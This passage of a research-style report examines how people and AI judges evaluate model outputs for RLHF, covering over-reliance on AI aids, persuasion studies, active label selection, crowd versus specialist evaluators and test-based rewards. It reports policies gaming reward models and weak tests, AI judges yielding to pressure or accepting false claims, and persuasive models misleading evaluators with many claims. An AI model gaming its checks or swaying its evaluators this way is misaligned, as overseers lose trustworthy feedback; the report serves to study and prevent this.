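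The ten people who worked without AI varied much more. Two were right 90% and 88% of the time, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern would make sense if seeing the same answer from GPT-4 made people's scores more similar.

Combining labels from several people improves accuracy less when they make the same mistakes. If people who work alone are right 73% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote of three is right 82% of the time. If people who see GPT-4's answer mostly repeat its mistakes, their majority vote will stay near 75%.

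Giving people more time also has limits. Recchia and colleagues told later participants that they could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did, even though each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Extra time helps only if people know what to check. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment could run the code, but they mostly tried simple inputs. A tool that automatically generated very large or unusual inputs might have helped them more than another ten minutes.

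Reference material can also mislead evaluators. If a reference solution has a bug, a correct program will look wrong when compared with it. A market report may reach a sound conclusion that differs from the expert's example. Reference answers are safest when a task has one right answer, because on open-ended work evaluators may reward similarity to the example rather than quality.

### Whether help informs or persuades

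Any aid that includes a model's opinion can make evaluators more accurate when the opinion is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 30% with incorrect advice. Their overall accuracy rises to 84% if the advice is correct 90% of the time, but falls to 60% if it is correct only half the time. In this example, the advice improves accuracy only if it is correct more than two thirds of the time.

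Training can push an aid towards that point, because the policy learns to produce the flawed responses that a critic and the evaluators who follow it tend to approve. An aid that was right 90% of the time in testing may be right much less often on the outputs that training favors. Developers would need to keep checking it against new gold labels as the policy changes.

Evidence on human–AI teams suggests that harmful reliance is common. Recchia and colleagues summarize a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions, the tasks closest to evaluation, but often did better at creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years showed no clear overall gain or loss.

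Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an aid cause people to rely on it too much. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with gold labels from careful reviewers. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Across ten experiments, the researchers varied how much of the fact-checker's work participants saw.

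The study focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker alone was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of people working alone was right on 71.3%. Showing people the fact-checker's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to trust it too much. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Based on the published totals, this version raised people's accuracy on these sentences to about 85%.

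People therefore benefited from a model that was less accurate than they were, as long as it gave them evidence to judge for themselves. But as participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that included more of the model's opinion made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid on new evaluators could easily overestimate its value to experienced ones.

Even plain evidence can sway evaluators, because someone has to choose what to include. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants searched the web freely, but they already knew GPT-4's answer. Searching made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. They may have counted every fact that supported part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. According to research that Jain and colleagues cite, asking evaluators for a judgment before they see any advice can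 reduce this problem.

Some current tools use a weaker safeguard. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see labels suggested by an AI judge along with highlighted claims. They must select a label themselves rather than approve the suggestion. This adds some effort, but a reviewer can still copy the suggested label without checking the claims. A developer could find out how often this happens by occasionally inserting suggestions they know are wrong.

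### What persuasion experiments add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well recent models change people's minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with a model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn cash prizes. In the first experiment, models moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 0–100 scale than the debaters did. In another, a model increased charity donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

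The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

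Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but this offers little protection in RLHF, because evaluators usually label material soon after reading it.

These persuasion results do not show that AI help makes evaluators less accurate. The participants gave opinions on policies or decided whether to donate, so their answers could not be scored as right or wrong. Nobody asked them to find errors or showed them the opposing case. The models were told to persuade, whereas a developer would normally tell a critic model to find faults. An evaluator who could check sources and earn a bonus for accuracy might be much harder to mislead.

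The results give developers a reason to limit the number of claims an aid can make. Evaluators can check a critique in a few minutes if it names its two most serious objections and quotes the evidence for each, but a list of 20 objections may persuade them by sheer number. A developer could compare the two kinds of critique by giving both to evaluators judging work with gold labels, and having the critic argue for the wrong verdict on some items. If the longer critiques raised accuracy when they were right but lowered it more than the shorter ones did when they were wrong, much of their apparent benefit would have come from persuasion.

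## Deciding which judgments to ask of people

At the pace of GDPval's first reviews, 1,000 hours of specialist time yield about 550 judgments. A policy in training may write hundreds of thousands of responses, so people can judge only a small fraction of them. A developer has to decide which items people should judge and who should judge them, and leave the rest to machines.

### Uncertainty that a label can reduce

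Active selection means choosing items by how much a reward model is likely to learn from their labels. Developers often do this with an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random values. The models make similar predictions except where the labels leave the answer open.

An average prediction of 50% can therefore mean two things. If every model predicts that A has a 50% chance of winning, they agree that the pair is a tie, and a label teaches nothing about which model is right. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is the same, but either answer will count heavily against half of the models. For $K$ models with predictions $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the expected information from one label is

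$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

In the first case this is 1 − 1, or zero bits. In the second it is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the evaluator chooses A, the models that predicted 90% go from 50% of the total weight to 90%.

A true tie can still be worth labeling while reward models disagree about it. If half of the models predict 50% and half predict 90%, one label yields about 0.15 bits, and ten labels would usually show which half is right. Once every model predicts 50%, more labels on that pair are wasted. A developer can't identify that point with a single reward model, because it outputs 50% both for a pair it has learned is a tie and for a pair it has learned nothing about.

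Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, turn this into a rule. Their algorithm randomly draws pairs of reward models that fit the labels so far, and asks for a new label only if the paired models disagree on average by more than a set amount about the reward gap between the two options being compared. They prove that, in simplified settings, this comes close to the best possible trade-off between the number of labels and the performance lost while learning.

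When people supply the labels, the developer should also divide the information each pair yields by the time it takes to judge. A pair that yields 0.15 bits in ten minutes provides 0.9 bits per hour, while one that yields 0.53 bits but takes two hours provides about 0.27.

### Why useful pairs are often hard to judge

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that developers should ask about near-ties, because small reward differences make a pair ambiguous and its label informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the size of a reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.045 for a gap of 3, so a label on the tie is more than five times as informative.

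But people are also least reliable on close pairs, and the example's figure of 0.53 bits holds only if nobody mislabels anything. If a quarter of the labels flip, the two groups of models should give A a 30% and a 70% chance of winning instead of 10% and 90%, and the information falls to 0.12 bits. If 40% flip, it falls to 0.02. A selection rule that ignores these errors will send people the pairs on which they mostly guess.

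Shared errors do more harm than guesses. If a false figure misleads every evaluator into choosing B when A is better, the first label cuts the weight on the correct models from 50% to 10%, and each further label lowers it further. In Wu's experiment with reversed labels, described earlier, errors also did the most damage when they fell on close pairs.

Developers can use a sample of gold labels to estimate evaluators' accuracy on each kind of item, and include it when they calculate the value of a label. On pairs where the models disagree and evaluators do badly, a few judgments made with more time and better tools will usually be worth more than many quick ones.

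### Tests of active selection

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The system, from Google DeepMind, trained a policy with 9 billion parameters. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response a person would choose in every possible pair. The system then sent out for labeling the pair whose predictions varied most across the networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

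One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Some of the benefit may therefore come from not asking people to choose between two versions of the same answer, and a developer could remove such pairs with a much simpler filter.

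Active selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The system also updated the policy after every batch of labels, while ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on responses from the original model, and frequent updates alone produced a large improvement. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but they extrapolated that figure from much smaller runs.

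*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from actively selecting which pairs of responses to label. The study trained four policies with up to 7 billion parameters using DPO, updating each policy as new labels arrived. The selection method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied rewards. Choosing pairs at random did about as well, and active selection made each round take about 20 times as long. That delay would hardly matter if every label took an expert an hour, but active selection would still need to improve the results. It helped the weakest policy, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

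*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on responses from 30 models. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, first for policies trained with DPO (averaged over four benchmarks), then for reward models (on RewardBench 2).

| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
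| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty produced worse policies than choosing them at random, and its small advantage for reward models was within the noise. Choosing pairs with a large gap worked well for both policies and reward models, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

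The last row is evidence against spending human time on clear-cut pairs. The method there always labels the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It uses no human judgments, yet it produced the best policies. DPO seems to benefit from training on a good answer paired with a bad one, even if nobody has checked them. The same data produced the worst reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A developer can probably generate clear pairs by machine and reserve human judgment for the comparisons that a reward model needs and a machine can't settle.

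Models, rather than human evaluators, supplied the labels in all three experiments. Asghari and colleagues drew theirs from the Bradley–Terry model, in which every error is random. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain if the selected pairs misled people.

### Crowd workers, specialists and users

Evaluators differ in what they can see as well as in what they cost.

| Evaluator | Cost | Accuracy | What they can observe |
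|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Low, and easy to recruit | Perhaps 62–76% on short replies | The response, and faults visible to a general reader |
| Specialist | About $86 for a GDPval review | Perhaps 82% on professional work | Faults that take training to recognize |
| User | Almost nothing to collect | Unknown, and mixed with personal taste | Whether the response worked for its purpose |

The accuracies are inferred from agreement rates on different tasks. The lowest is for participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment, who matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. If those labels are 76% accurate and the errors are independent, the participants were right about 62% of the time.

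A crowd worker's label at 62% accuracy carries 0.04 bits, and a specialist's at 82% carries 0.32, so one specialist label carries about as much information as eight crowd labels. If the specialist label costs $86, crowd labels are the better purchase at less than about $11 each. But crowd workers would probably be less accurate on professional work. At 55% accuracy, it would take about 44 of their labels to match the specialist's, and each would be worth less than $2. That would be unfair pay for a careful comparison of two long documents, which takes anyone about an hour. Crowd workers are therefore better suited to short responses and to questions about what ordinary readers understand or like.

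Specialists are accurate only within their field. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two in-house annotators, one of them an expert in code and mathematics, checked 110 revised answers to difficult questions. They marked 16 as too unfamiliar to judge. They also said they couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new errors.

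Users know what they wanted and can run the code or cook the recipe, while an evaluator who only reads the response has to predict what will happen. But users usually see one response instead of two, comment only when they feel like it, and can't report a flaw they haven't noticed. Their ratings also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

### What users notice and AI judges miss

A message such as "that deletes all the accounts, not just the inactive ones" identifies a fault, whereas a thumbs-down records only displeasure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much such messages help a model revise its answer. They took 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each answer in four different ways, such as removing an essential detail or swapping cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the damaged answers with or without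 simulated user feedback.

| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The researchers also took 1,000 comments from real conversations. They first removed comments that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. An AI model estimated that just under half of the comments applied to everyone. Gemini resolved 89% of the problems with the comments and 70% without them, while Qwen resolved 53% with them and 26% without. These figures are less certain because an AI model decided whether each problem was resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's on real comments (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors).

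AI judges often failed to recognize the improvement. The researchers selected cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two revisions. On inserted errors, it preferred the correct revision 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both and 80.9% when Qwen had. On real comments, the figures were 34% and 54%. Guessing wouldn't score 50%, because the judge could also call a tie. Still, a developer who relied on these verdicts would often have concluded that the feedback was useless.

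The same judge had preferred the original answer to the damaged one at least 96% of the time when the two differed in almost nothing but the errors. It could recognize the errors but seems to have missed them when there were other changes too. Revisions made without feedback changed style more and substance less, and the judge tended to favor them for it.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged pairs of Qwen's revisions less accurately on problems it could fix only with feedback. It was right 72.2% of the time on these, compared with 87.7% on problems it could fix without help. User comments may therefore be most valuable where AI judges are least able to confirm them. The study tested revisions, not training, so it doesn't show how much a policy would learn from such comments.

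### AI judges under pressure

Wu also tested whether AI judges detect false claims about which response they chose. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then thanked each model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked why that response was better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

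The models could usually catch the false claim by rereading their own explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, four became much more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error affected the other two. An AI judge that starts out 80% accurate and switches that often, whether its first choice was right or wrong, ends up about 25% accurate.

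In ordinary labeling nobody argues with the judge after it has chosen, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of AI labels are unreliable. The result matters more when people discuss a verdict with a judge, or when a policy learns to include claims about its own quality in its responses. Most of the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may resist pressure better.

### Whether AI judges remove human error

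AI judges don't get tired or skip pages to finish sooner, and developers can ask them the same question many times. This removes some random error. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) had several now-obsolete language models decide which of two positions in a simple maze was closer to the goal. Mixtral was right 76% of the time in the easiest maze, and a scoring model trained on its answers was right 89% of the time. In a harder maze, Llama 3 8B was right only 54% of the time, and a scoring model trained on its answers was right just 55% of the time.

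Lin and colleagues then rewarded an agent for the change in score from one position to the next. If the language model contradicts itself about two positions, their scores end up close together, so the agent gets almost no reward for moving between them. This protects the agent from inconsistent answers, but a judge that gives the same wrong answer every time still produces a large, misleading reward.

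Using one AI judge for a whole dataset makes such errors more likely to spread, because even thirty thousand labels from one model have the same blind spots. Many judges have learned from human preferences, so they can inherit people's bias toward long, confident answers. They also add other biases, such as favoring their own writing. A panel of different models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

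Training can then exploit those mistakes. When Oh and colleagues used a small reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of its comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that strong AI judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar responses better than reward models trained on human labels. These judges are too expensive to run on everything, so the method uses them only when the reward model is uncertain.

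A stronger judge also helps with the blind spots that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. Qwen3-8B was right 67.6% of the time on pairs of its own revisions, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.8%. But a company training the most capable model has no stronger judge. AI judges can replace a careless human reader at a low price, but they are likely to miss what the policy misses on work at the limit of the policy's ability.

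### Sending some items to people

People and AI judges can be equally accurate overall and still do better together. Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, people are right on 85% and 80%, and a fifth of the pairs are hard. Each is right on 84% of all pairs. If people judge only the hard pairs and the AI judge does the rest, accuracy rises to 88%. If people judge a random fifth instead, it stays at 84%.

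It is hard to know which pairs to send to people. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labeled by both people and a language model, to train reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels. They then trained another model to predict a reward model's performance from the mixture used to train it, and searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. That mixture produced a better reward model than human labels or AI labels alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets.

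Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on certain kinds of prompt, such as those with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intent. This is one of the few routing results based on labels from real evaluators. But those evaluators judged ordinary chat responses, and on complex tasks people may do no better than the AI judge on the pairs that are hard for it.

In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything first. A reward model learns from those labels, and people correct the items whose scores fit their labels badly. The next reward model is trained on the corrected items and those the language model probably labeled correctly, and the cycle repeats. The paper claims that this matches the quality of fully human labels while saving most of the human effort.

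This method can catch labels that conflict with the general pattern, but it misses errors the AI judge makes consistently. If the judge always approves reports with invented sources, the reward model will learn to approve them too, and none of those labels will look suspicious. A developer should have people check a random sample of the labels that the system classifies as safe. If specialists check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At 109 minutes each, this would take 545 hours, more than half of a 1,000-hour budget, but methods such as CleanRM could reuse the gold labels.

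People often disagree because their views conflict, according to the abstract of a talk at ICML, a machine learning conference. Pairs that cause this kind of disagreement need judgments from several people, even if each judgment is less consistent. Sending these pairs only to the most accurate evaluator, whether an AI judge or a single specialist, would replace the disagreement with one answer.

### Rewards that a program can check

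On some tasks, no person has to judge each response. A developer can run a program against a set of tests and give it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For mathematics written in a formal language, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The policy can then make thousands of attempts without taking up anyone's time.

People still have to decide what to check. If the tests for a sorting program confirm only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

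An hour spent on the tests can be worth far more than an hour comparing two programs. If the policy attempts a task 1,000 times, a better test improves the reward for all 1,000 attempts. A missing test also affects all of them in the same direction, so it acts like a shared error, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Developers can look for such gaps by asking specialists to examine a few of the programs that passed. Each flaw they find can become a new test, so the policy can't keep earning rewards for programs with that flaw. But many important qualities are hard to test. A program may pass every test and still be difficult to maintain, or solve a problem the user didn't have.

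For some tasks, a program can check only part of the result. In a market report, for example, it can confirm that the totals add up and that each quoted figure appears in the cited source. Evaluators can then spend their time judging whether the sources are trustworthy and the forecast is plausible.
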